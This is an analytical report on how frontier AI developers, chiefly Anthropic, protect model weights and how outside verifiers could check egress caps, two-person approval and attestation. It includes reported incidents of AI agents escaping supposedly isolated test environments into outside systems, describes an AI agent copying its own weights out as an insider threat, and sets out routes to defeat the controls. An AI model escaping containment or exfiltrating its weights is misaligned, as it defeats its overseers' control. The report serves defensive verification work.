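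## Which of these controls are in use, and has anyone outside checked them?

Anthropic says it uses two of the three controls: a limit on how fast data can leave the places where it keeps weights, and a rule that a second employee must approve access to the weights. Its main public documents do not report an outside test of either control, and they do not list attestation, the third control, among its main protections for weights.

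Anthropic described both controls in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports more than 100 new security controls in all. ASL-3 differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, which was meant to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs, whereas ASL-3 does not cover threats from employees with access to the weights.

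### What Anthropic has disclosed

The ASL-3 plans that Anthropic published in October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page, already included approval by several people and decoy copies of the weights, but no limit on outgoing data. Anthropic introduced that limit in May 2025 and called it preliminary and experimental. It expected to lower the permitted rate over time, until even a thief with deep access to its systems would find it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed. The initial rate was presumably not yet that low.

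Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes network-level restrictions that make stealing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect. Anthropic did not publish the rate limit. The description would fit a limit of 1 GB per second, at which a terabyte can leave in 17 minutes, or 1 MB per second, at which it takes 12 days. Anthropic also does not say whether an administrator could raise the limit over the network. If one could, the limit is closer to a firewall rule than to the hardware cap in the SL5 draft.

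Anthropic describes its two-person rule in more detail. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This seems to be an approval step in software, since Anthropic does not mention splitting a decryption key among several people.

The February report lists ten "notable" weight-security controls, including approved-software lists for staff laptops, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and a rule that rejects sensitive operations from unapproved network locations. These are sensible protections against ordinary hackers, but most depend on software settings, so an outsider would find them hard to check. Confidential computing is not on the list, although Anthropic had co-written a design for it the year before.

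Anthropic is working on stricter measures. In May 2026 it wrote in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, that it doubted isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much that security would slow its staff. It had put less effort into physical security to match, but planned to move some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

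The same update describes a prototype that checks whether answers from Anthropic's live service came from a particular set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began signing all the text its models produce internally, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault. Such checks could eventually help against a thief who hides weights in answers.

### The insiders that ASL-3 leaves out

In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. The earlier policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The revised policy excludes all sophisticated insiders, which Anthropic defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

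That definition covers everyone who can make a request under the two-person rule. The rule may still stop such a person, since a colleague has to agree, but Anthropic does not claim that its protections as a whole would. "ASL-3" therefore does not assure a domestic regulator that a rogue employee would be stopped.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry. Developers whose AI could automate the work of top research teams should show that even malicious insiders, up to the chief executive, could not use it to cause a catastrophe. They should also have security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 at that stage. Anthropic does not promise to meet these recommendations on its own, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace.

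That may describe the competition fairly, but it gives a verifier a recommendation to check against instead of a commitment. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

Anthropic plans to rely more on monitoring its own staff. By January 2027 it wants central records of all its critical AI development work, with AI systems searching them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. This could catch an employee who does something unusual, but Anthropic would keep the records and run the AI that reads them.

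### The dispute over cloud companies

Anthropic's models also run in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka (2025) argued that this probably breached the company's own policy (the RSP), which committed it to protecting its weights from corporate espionage teams. If a senior executive at one of the three cloud companies ordered such a team to take the weights, he wrote, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs or redirect a new copy of the model to a different machine. Anthropic probably has no cameras there, and even if it did, it could hardly confirm that they covered every machine.

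Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, replied that the company applies ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and makes no exceptions for the companies Habryka named. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, instead said he thought the May 2025 revision had put Habryka's scenario out of scope, because people at a cloud company with authorised access count as insiders. He also doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from their partners.

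Habryka objected that readers would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that, on Karnofsky's reading, the excluded group could include 2,000 to 3,000 people, while he and others had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky disputed this and thought that people outside Anthropic were a minority of the group. He later explained that he counted cloud staff as attackers ASL-3 should stop if they can touch the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was well protected against them, though he did not know all the details of how it had vetted its partners.

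The likelihood of such a theft is a matter of opinion. Habryka estimated a chance of about 6% that one of the three companies would think it worth attempting within a year, and he did not consider Anthropic's choice especially reckless. His point about wording is stronger, because nine months after the revision, the February 2026 report still defined sophisticated insiders as "insiders who have persistent access" or can request it, without saying whose employees count.

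The dispute also affects what an inspector has to check. An inspector who visited only Anthropic's premises could not confirm a cap on outgoing data, because complete copies of the weights are stored in other companies' buildings. In 2025 Anthropic listed security measures that its partners must match, including logging, penetration tests and approval for deploying models. The list does not mention limits on outgoing data, though it is not exhaustive.

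### What Anthropic keeps back

In its February report, Anthropic withheld part of its description of the two-person rule, citing public safety. It withheld more in the next report. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, Anthropic listed ten similar controls and redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying the six. If every set of six controls were equally likely to be the redacted six, there would be an 87% chance that the cap, the two-person rule or both have a hidden caveat. The caveats may be minor, but readers can't tell.

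There is a good reason for the redactions, since a list of gaps and exceptions would help a thief. But some facts about a control are less dangerous to publish than others. An intruder who has reached the enclave can probably measure the cap himself, so publishing the rate would help him little, and it would let outsiders calculate how long a theft would take. There is a much stronger case for keeping secret which connections bypass the cap.

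Anthropic's ordinary staff can read the unredacted risk reports, and all full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, as can the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. An employee who knows a claim is false can report it through an internal channel, and Anthropic promises not to use contracts to stop staff from raising safety concerns in public. These measures are a real check on a company that might lie to a domestic regulator, but a spy on the staff could also read what Anthropic withholds from outsiders.

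### What outsiders have examined

Anthropic says that third parties audited its early ASL-3 design and suggested important improvements. It also holds general security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, some of which required audits, and it hires specialists to simulate attacks. But it has not published what the auditors or specialists found about the cap or the two-person rule, and the general certificates may not cover either control.

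METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has had closer access. In March 2026, it published a review of Anthropic's unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). Anthropic supplied the report and other materials. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, but only the section on AI systems that automate research (METR, 2026). Both reviews are useful assessments of Anthropic's written arguments, but neither required METR to measure the traffic leaving a data centre.

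A METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors how Anthropic's own staff use its AI, and found several weaknesses. Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The controls on the weights need this kind of test, because it revealed weaknesses that the company did not know about.

| Measure | What Anthropic has stated | Outside check that Anthropic or the checker has reported |
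|---|---|---|
| Cap on outgoing data | In use since May 2025; no rate published | No result published |
| Second person's approval for access to weights | In use; part of the description redacted | No result published |
| Attestation for machines that hold weights | Not among its ten notable controls | None |
| ASL-3 security controls as a whole | More than 100 new controls in May 2025 | Third parties audited an early design and suggested improvements |
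| Monitoring of AI use inside the company | In use, with incomplete coverage | A METR staff member found several weaknesses |

Anthropic's claims about weight security do not currently require outside review. Version 3.0 of its policy requires a full external review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that could double the pace of AI progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic estimates its own research is moving at less than twice its former speed. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review anyway, but it had not requested one for the August report. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, also notes this and recommends that the Trust request one next time.

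A review under these rules might reveal little about how well the weights are protected. Anthropic wants reviewers experienced in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from finding an undeclared cable. The policy also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures, but not whether those procedures work.

### Why a company's word is not enough

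A company can honestly report that a control is working and be wrong. From May 2025 to April 2026, all traffic from the outside contractors who rate Anthropic's models ran without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. The setting that switched off the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught, so nothing in the logs drew attention to the gap. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no sign of worrying misuse.

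Those filters guard against misuse of a model, not theft of its weights, but a cap could fail in the same way. An engineer might route a new connection around it for a good reason, and the counter on the capped line would still show normal traffic. A tester could have found the missing filter by sending one forbidden biology question through a contractor's account. A tester could also find a bypass by sending dummy data through it, provided they knew which connection to try.

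Anthropic also learned late that some test environments were less isolated than it thought. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which its models got into real computer systems during security tests, because a mistake in an outside company's test environment had left them with internet access. A weight enclave should have far fewer connections than that test environment, but the incidents show that an organisation can believe a network is closed when it isn't.

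### Other developers

Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet protect its weights from sophisticated insiders or from states that exploit new chains of software flaws. Anthropic knows its own systems, but its claim about OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI is an informed opinion, because it cannot inspect their data centres. It also gives two reasons to expect the problem to grow. Developers keep adding data centres whose security varies, and stealing weights becomes more attractive as developers make models harder to misuse through their public services.

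Meta has published the weights of its Llama models, and the Chinese company Alibaba has published those of the Qwen models used in several of the experiments on theft. Anyone can download these weights, so the three controls do nothing to protect them after release. The controls could still matter in the months before a release and for models that a developer keeps private.

### Standards that a checker could use

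An auditor who wanted to go beyond a company's own list could start with RAND's SL3 report of August 2026. The auditor could mark each of its 262 controls as present, missing or untested, so the company could not leave out an awkward one unnoticed. Two companies checked against the same list would also be easier to compare than two that each chose ten controls to describe.

The SL5 Standard is less ready for this use. It was published as a preliminary draft in March 2026 and updated in June. The March draft contains no figure that an auditor could compare with a developer's cap.

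Neither document specifies how thorough the audit should be. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose in their work for AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports appear closest to the lowest level, because METR relied largely on what the company gave it. At the next level, auditors gather most of the evidence themselves, so they could interview the people who approve access to the weights and try to gain access with only one approval.

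Checking Anthropic's cap at the "treaty-grade" Level 4 would require unannounced visits to the data centres, repeated measurements by independent teams, dismantling of sample devices, and hardware attestation between visits. Anthropic could not grant this access alone, because the weights are also stored in data centres run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each of those companies would have to let inspectors open equipment in buildings that serve many other customers.

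### Who gets access next

Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company, with more access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. It plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such work, including who should pay the evaluators and how to protect their independence. For the security of model weights, it will matter whether the evaluators may test the network and the approval system or only the models.

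OpenAI announced four outside assessors in November 2026 to work on alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and monitoring. The announced work does not include weight security, so a good result from them would not confirm a cap or a two-person rule. Monitoring records might show an AI agent trying to copy its own weights, but they might not show a human thief.

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September 2026, has a clause on external auditors. An auditor of a company's internal controls could examine who has access to the weights, but because the agreement is voluntary, the auditor would have no legal power to insist on it. The company would therefore decide, through its instructions to the auditor, how much the audit covers the weights.

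The European Union's 2026 requests about security practices come closer to the subject. A company's written answer is still its own statement, but it is more valuable if the regulator can compare it with documents or test it on site, and if the company risks a penalty for a false answer.

Audits under an Illinois law, SB 315, start in 2028. A company would find it harder to avoid a legally required audit than a voluntary one. But the audits would do little for weight security if they only checked that a company had followed its own published plan, because the plan might not cover the employees who can access the weights.

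## How much of the insider and intrusion risk do these controls remove?

If an auditor has tested all three controls at a developer and found that they work, the weights are much safer from a hacker abroad or a single dishonest administrator. The controls add little protection against the developer's own government, which can order a handover, and none if someone copied the weights before the controls existed.

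The six scenarios below concern a 1 TB model in an enclave with an egress cap of 10 kB per second. Any two of a small group of approvers can release the weight key, raise the cap or change the list of approved software. A key service gives the weight key only to listed machines that attest to running approved software.

### Six ways to take the weights

A remote intruder doesn't need a key if he can break into a machine that is already running the model. Confidential computing makes this harder, but a flaw in the approved software could let him in without changing the hash in the attestation report. The cap on outbound data would then limit how fast he could send out the weights, so his success would depend on how long he could stay hidden.

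In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid a backdoor in updates to widely used software. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, describes the attack in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). About 18,000 organisations installed the backdoor, and the group used it to get into more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the Pentagon. It had an estimated 14 months of undetected access. In 14 months, a connection capped at 10 kB per second can send out about 370 GB, enough to steal a 1 TB model compressed threefold. If the thief could compress the model tenfold, the cap would have to be below about 2.7 kB per second to prevent the theft for that long. The verifier's counter would show traffic close to the cap for months, but a busy research lab could produce the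 same reading.

An administrator acting alone starts with legitimate access, and the quorum is the main defence against him. He cannot decrypt the stored weights, raise the cap or approve his own program unless a colleague agrees. If the colleague refuses, the log records the refused request. He can still attack a running machine, and he probably has a better chance of success than an outsider because he knows the systems. The cap slows him as much as it would an outsider.

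A quorum protects less when many people can give consent. Nevo argued that no head of a frontier lab has 50 employees who each have at most a 2% chance of stealing the weights. Even at 2% each, if all 50 could copy the weights alone, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would steal them. If a theft needed two of the 50, the chance would still be 26%.

An AI agent that helps run the developer's systems can also act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues count a model that tries to copy itself out of those systems as a distinct form of insider threat, and say that the defences against it largely overlap with the defences against state attackers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* adds that a malicious employee could hijack a well-behaved model and make it hand over its own weights. The cap limits an agent as much as a person.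 The quorum works only if people, rather than other copies of the agent, give the consent.

Two insiders who collude can meet a quorum of two, so every protection that depends on the same approvers fails at once. They can export the weights, raise a cap that software controls, or put their own program on the approved list and have the key service send it the key. Their approvals look the same in the log as honest ones. A quorum of three would stop this pair. The developer could also give each power to a separate group. Two people who controlled only the approved list would then still have to get the weights out under a cap they cannot raise. If the cap is an electrical filter behind the verifier's seal, they would have to break the seal to change it.

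A drive carried out of the building bypasses the cap. If it holds an encrypted copy, the thief also needs the key, which the quorum and the key service protect. But the key is so small that an accomplice who has broken into a machine holding it can send it out under the cap almost instantly. A theft split in this way defeats both the cap and the encryption. The SL5 draft also makes an illicit drive harder to spot, because developers have to use encrypted drives for any transfer too large for the cap, so drives may routinely leave the enclave. A verifier would notice a missing drive only if someone independent of the company counted and sealed the drives.

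If the developer's own government orders it to hand over the model weights, the people who run the controls will carry out the order. The key holders will approve access, the guards will open the door, and technicians will copy the weights to a drive or connect a faster network line to send them out. Giving a neutral party a share of the decryption key would protect the stored copy of the weights, but not the copy in a running machine's memory. If the government sends soldiers, the verifier will learn of it when the cameras shut off, but if the government acts quietly, the verifier may see only valid approvals and perhaps a broken seal.

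The controls don't affect copies of the weights that somebody took before the developer installed the controls. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. An inspector could correctly conclude that every control works while a copy remains on an old laptop. The developer can avoid this problem with its next model by keeping it inside the enclave from the first checkpoint. The old copy loses commercial value as better models appear, but Nevo pointed out that this doesn't reduce the risk of misuse, because a model that can help somebody do something terrible can still do so after its developer has built a better one.

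| Scenario | Egress cap | Quorum of two | Attested key release | What a verifier would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Slows him, by months or years | Stops him raising the cap; does not protect running machines | Stops altered software; misses a flaw in approved software | A line running nearly full, or nothing unusual |
| Administrator acting alone | Slows him | Stops exports and changes to the controls | Keeps the key from his own program | A refused request, if he makes one |
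| Two colluding insiders | Slows them, unless they can raise it | Misses | Misses, if they control the approved list | Valid approvals, or a broken seal |
| Drive carried out | Misses | Stops the theft if the drive is encrypted and the key stays inside | Makes an unencrypted copy harder to make | A missing drive, if somebody independent counts them |
| Handover ordered by the government | Misses | Misses, unless an outsider holds a share | Misses | Alarms if it is open; perhaps nothing if it is secret |
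| Copy taken before the controls | Misses | Misses | Misses | Controls working normally |

### Shared strengths and shared failures

Each control covers a weakness in another, so an intruder who gets past one will usually face another. Attestation does not reveal flaws in approved software, but the cap limits what a compromised server can send. The quorum must approve changes to the cap, so an intruder with one administrator's password cannot raise it. Attestation checks the code that uses the keys after the holders have released them. Thiergart and colleagues intend the physical bandwidth limit as the last control, to prevent theft of the weights even if other measures fail.

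Some failures defeat several controls together, as the two colluding approvers do. A shared supplier could also cause such a failure. If the counter on the outgoing line, the approval system and the key service all install one company's updates, a compromised update like the one in the SolarWinds attack could reach all three at once. The SL5 draft already requires encryption devices from two different suppliers on links between sites, and a developer could apply the same rule to its other controls. A cap made from an electrical filter avoids this risk because it needs no updates.

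A thief who extracts a chip's signing key can fake the chip's location, as Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024, and the attacks published in 2025 showed that he can also fake its software report. If he also has an encrypted copy of the weights and can reach the key service, he can pose as a listed machine and receive the weight key. He then has the whole model after sending at most a few kilobytes through the cap.

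All three controls also depend on the developer drawing the enclave's boundary correctly. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how AI agents at both companies got out of internal tests and into other companies' systems, although staff had believed the test environments were isolated. A developer's network diagram shows only what its engineers believe, so a verifier should also test the boundary from the inside.

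### An illustrative estimate

Nobody has the data to make a real estimate of how much risk these controls remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It evidently does not count the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models as thefts, and a theft that stayed secret would not appear in any public record. The numbers below are invented to show how the controls combine.

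Suppose that, while a model is worth stealing, there is a 10% chance that somebody takes the weights over the network, a 5% chance that somebody carries them out on removable media, and a 5% chance that the government orders a handover. Suppose also that the controls reduce the network risk to 1% and the removable-media risk to 2%, but don't change the handover risk. If the three risks are independent, the chance that at least one of these happens falls from 18.8% to 7.8%.

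More than 60% of the remaining risk comes from the ordered handover, which no device can reliably detect. Eliminating the network risk would now remove only one percentage point, while halving the handover risk would remove two and a half. A verifier in this position would gain little from asking for an even lower cap.

Other assumptions change the result considerably:

| Change to the assumptions | Risk without controls | Risk with controls | Share of risk removed |
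|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% | 60% |
| No risk of an ordered handover, as a domestic auditor might assume | 15% | 3% | 80% |
| Ordered handover at 15%, as a rival state might fear | 30% | 18% | 40% |
| The cap and attestation only halve the network risk, as at a busy public service | 20% | 12% | 40% |
| A 5% chance that somebody already has a copy | 25% | 13% | 48% |
| Every thief blocked on the network tries removable media instead | 20% | 11.6% | 42% |
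| A one-in-five chance of an unknown hole that makes the controls useless | 20% | 10.4% | 48% |
| Ordered handover at 15%, a possible earlier copy and a possible unknown hole together | 35% | 25.4% | 27% |

The row for thieves who change route assumes that the controls on removable media stop three in five of them, the same share as before. Simply adding up the risks leaves out these changes of route, because it assumes each thief will try only one method. A foreign intelligence service that can't get in through the network will probably look for an employee to bribe.

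Even a one-in-five chance that an unknown hole makes the controls useless raises the total only from 8% to 10.4%, because the controls still work in the other four cases. The risks that the controls don't address matter more, and for those a verifier needs evidence from people. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, and note that they have a strong precedent and can cover many kinds of claim. An engineer could report a secret copy whether it was made last week or before the inspectors first arrived, but he would be taking a great personal risk if his own government had ordered it.

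### Ideas that fit in a conversation

An egress cap works because weights are large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls weights "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise them or pass them on by speaking. The methods used to build a model lack this protection.

In July 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which defines algorithmic insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a better training procedure, a way of cleaning data or a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Some insights can leak in a brief conversation or from a screen that somebody else can see. The researchers found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect.

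A bandwidth cap barely protects insights about how to train models. At 10 kB per second, a 2 kB description of a training method would get out in a fifth of a second, and a complete training system with 50,000 lines of code, at about 40 bytes a line, would take little more than three minutes. Most insights also exist outside the enclave, in researchers' memories, documents and messages. Two-person approval and attestation don't stop researchers from sharing what they remember.

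The study drew on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. It lists 44 ways to steal insights, including six that were not in its earlier work on weights. The new ones include drawing information out of staff in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder, and learning from former employees. The experts rated threats that work through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

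Recent cases show how such information can leak even if the weights do not. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive meeting room. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data (The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says*). In 2023, an outsider got into OpenAI's systems and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company (The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told reporters that anyone with access to its main code repository could see technical details of many projects. OpenAI says the repository does not contain model weights or critical details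 of its models.

The Indian Express also reports that a jury convicted a former Google employee in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology. According to TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, prosecutors alleged that he had evaded Google's data loss prevention systems, which are meant to stop sensitive files from leaving. A cap on a weight enclave would not have affected any of these incidents.

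A thief who steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, while one who steals a research insight needs computing power, data and engineers to use it but can apply it to every model they train afterwards. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival who learned two years' worth of methods could match a model's performance using about an eighth of the computing power.

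Whether this undermines verification depends on what the parties have agreed. If they want to account for every copy of a particular model, a leaked training method does not create another copy, and the three controls still serve their purpose. If they want to preserve one side's lead or keep dangerous abilities from spreading, securing the weights leaves a large gap. Developers can narrow it by dividing knowledge among separate teams so that few people know everything. The highest of the RAND study's five levels also includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work and living quarters on site. A verifier can check that the living quarters exist, but cannot check whether the people living there have kept the model's workings secret.

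### Is partial security enough for an agreement?

Supporters of such controls don't claim that they stop every theft. Scher and Thiergart think countries can probably verify many kinds of AI agreement, even at short notice, given enough political will and some cooperation from the monitored side. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of further research, but they argue that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology. They also discuss verifying a training limit by showing that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few to exceed it. Similarly, a verifier could show that the unexamined traffic was too small to contain the model's weights.

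Slowing a theft also gives a verifier more chances to catch it. At 10 kB per second, a thief who has compressed a 1 TB model tenfold needs 116 days, which would span at least three monthly inspections. If each inspection has a 30% chance of exposing him, the chance that at least one of three does is 66%. A theft that takes one day would usually fall between inspections. Gekker and colleagues add that weight theft could erase years of a country's lead and make an AI race worse. They think hardware that keeps custody of weights could give states a basis for commitments that others can check.

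Raising the cost of theft deters criminals more than states. In RAND's classification, which the 2026 study reuses, a criminal group spends up to $1 million and several months on an operation. A standard operation by a leading state uses about 100 people for a year and up to $10 million, and the most capable states can run more than 100 of these a year. Nevo valued frontier weights at no less than hundreds of millions of dollars. Raising the cost of theft from $1 million to $10 million would put the weights beyond most criminals, but a leading state would still find them cheap. To make such a state hesitate, the controls would have to make theft require one of its few top-priority operations, which can cost up to $1 billion.

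Sceptics worry that people will conclude more from a partial check than it shows. Even a strict draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), warns that current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify AI agreements, acknowledges that it leaves active concealment under-investigated. It also does not cover how two rivals would verify each other's enforcement, or what should happen after one catches the other cheating. These gaps concern AI chips, but an agreement on weights would have the same ones. For example, a state has less reason to leave a seal intact if nobody has decided how to respond to a broken one.

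Paperwork can falsely reassure a domestic regulator. California requires the largest developers to report regularly on the risks of using their models internally. According to Transformer, companies file these reports privately, a single adviser reviews them, and the law sets no minimum standard for their quality. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told Transformer that "There's no way to know from the outside" what the reports contain. A physical test of a cap is much better evidence than such a report, but officials may still infer too much from it.

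A passed inspection can be weak evidence that a rival has no hidden copy of its weights. Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival keeps such a copy at another site. If the rival is honest, its declared site would pass inspection 95% of the time, failing only because of faulty equipment. If the rival is cheating, the declared site would still pass 90% of the time, because the hidden copy is elsewhere. After a pass, the verifier should still put the chance of a hidden copy at 9.5%, though a minister who hears that the site passed may well assume it is close to zero.

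False assurance does harm if people act on it. A state that believes its rival's model is secure may stop looking for stolen copies, or slow its own research more than it otherwise would, so a theft then does more damage. In the basic estimate, the controls reduce the chance of a theft from 20% to 8%, so they are still worthwhile unless misplaced confidence makes each theft more than 2.5 times as damaging. That limit rises to five times under the domestic auditor's assumptions, which leaves a wide margin, but falls to about 1.4 times under the most pessimistic assumptions for a rival state.

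Whether the reduction in risk is enough also depends on what the parties want to prevent. If they want to slow a race or make theft expensive, halving the risk is a real gain. If a single undeclared copy would defeat the agreement, as Scher and Thiergart fear for agreements on how models may be used, a remaining risk of 18% or 25% may be too high to justify any concession in return. Verifiers can reduce overconfidence by reporting on each route separately, so that nobody mistakes a tested cap for evidence supporting a government's promise that it has no other copy.
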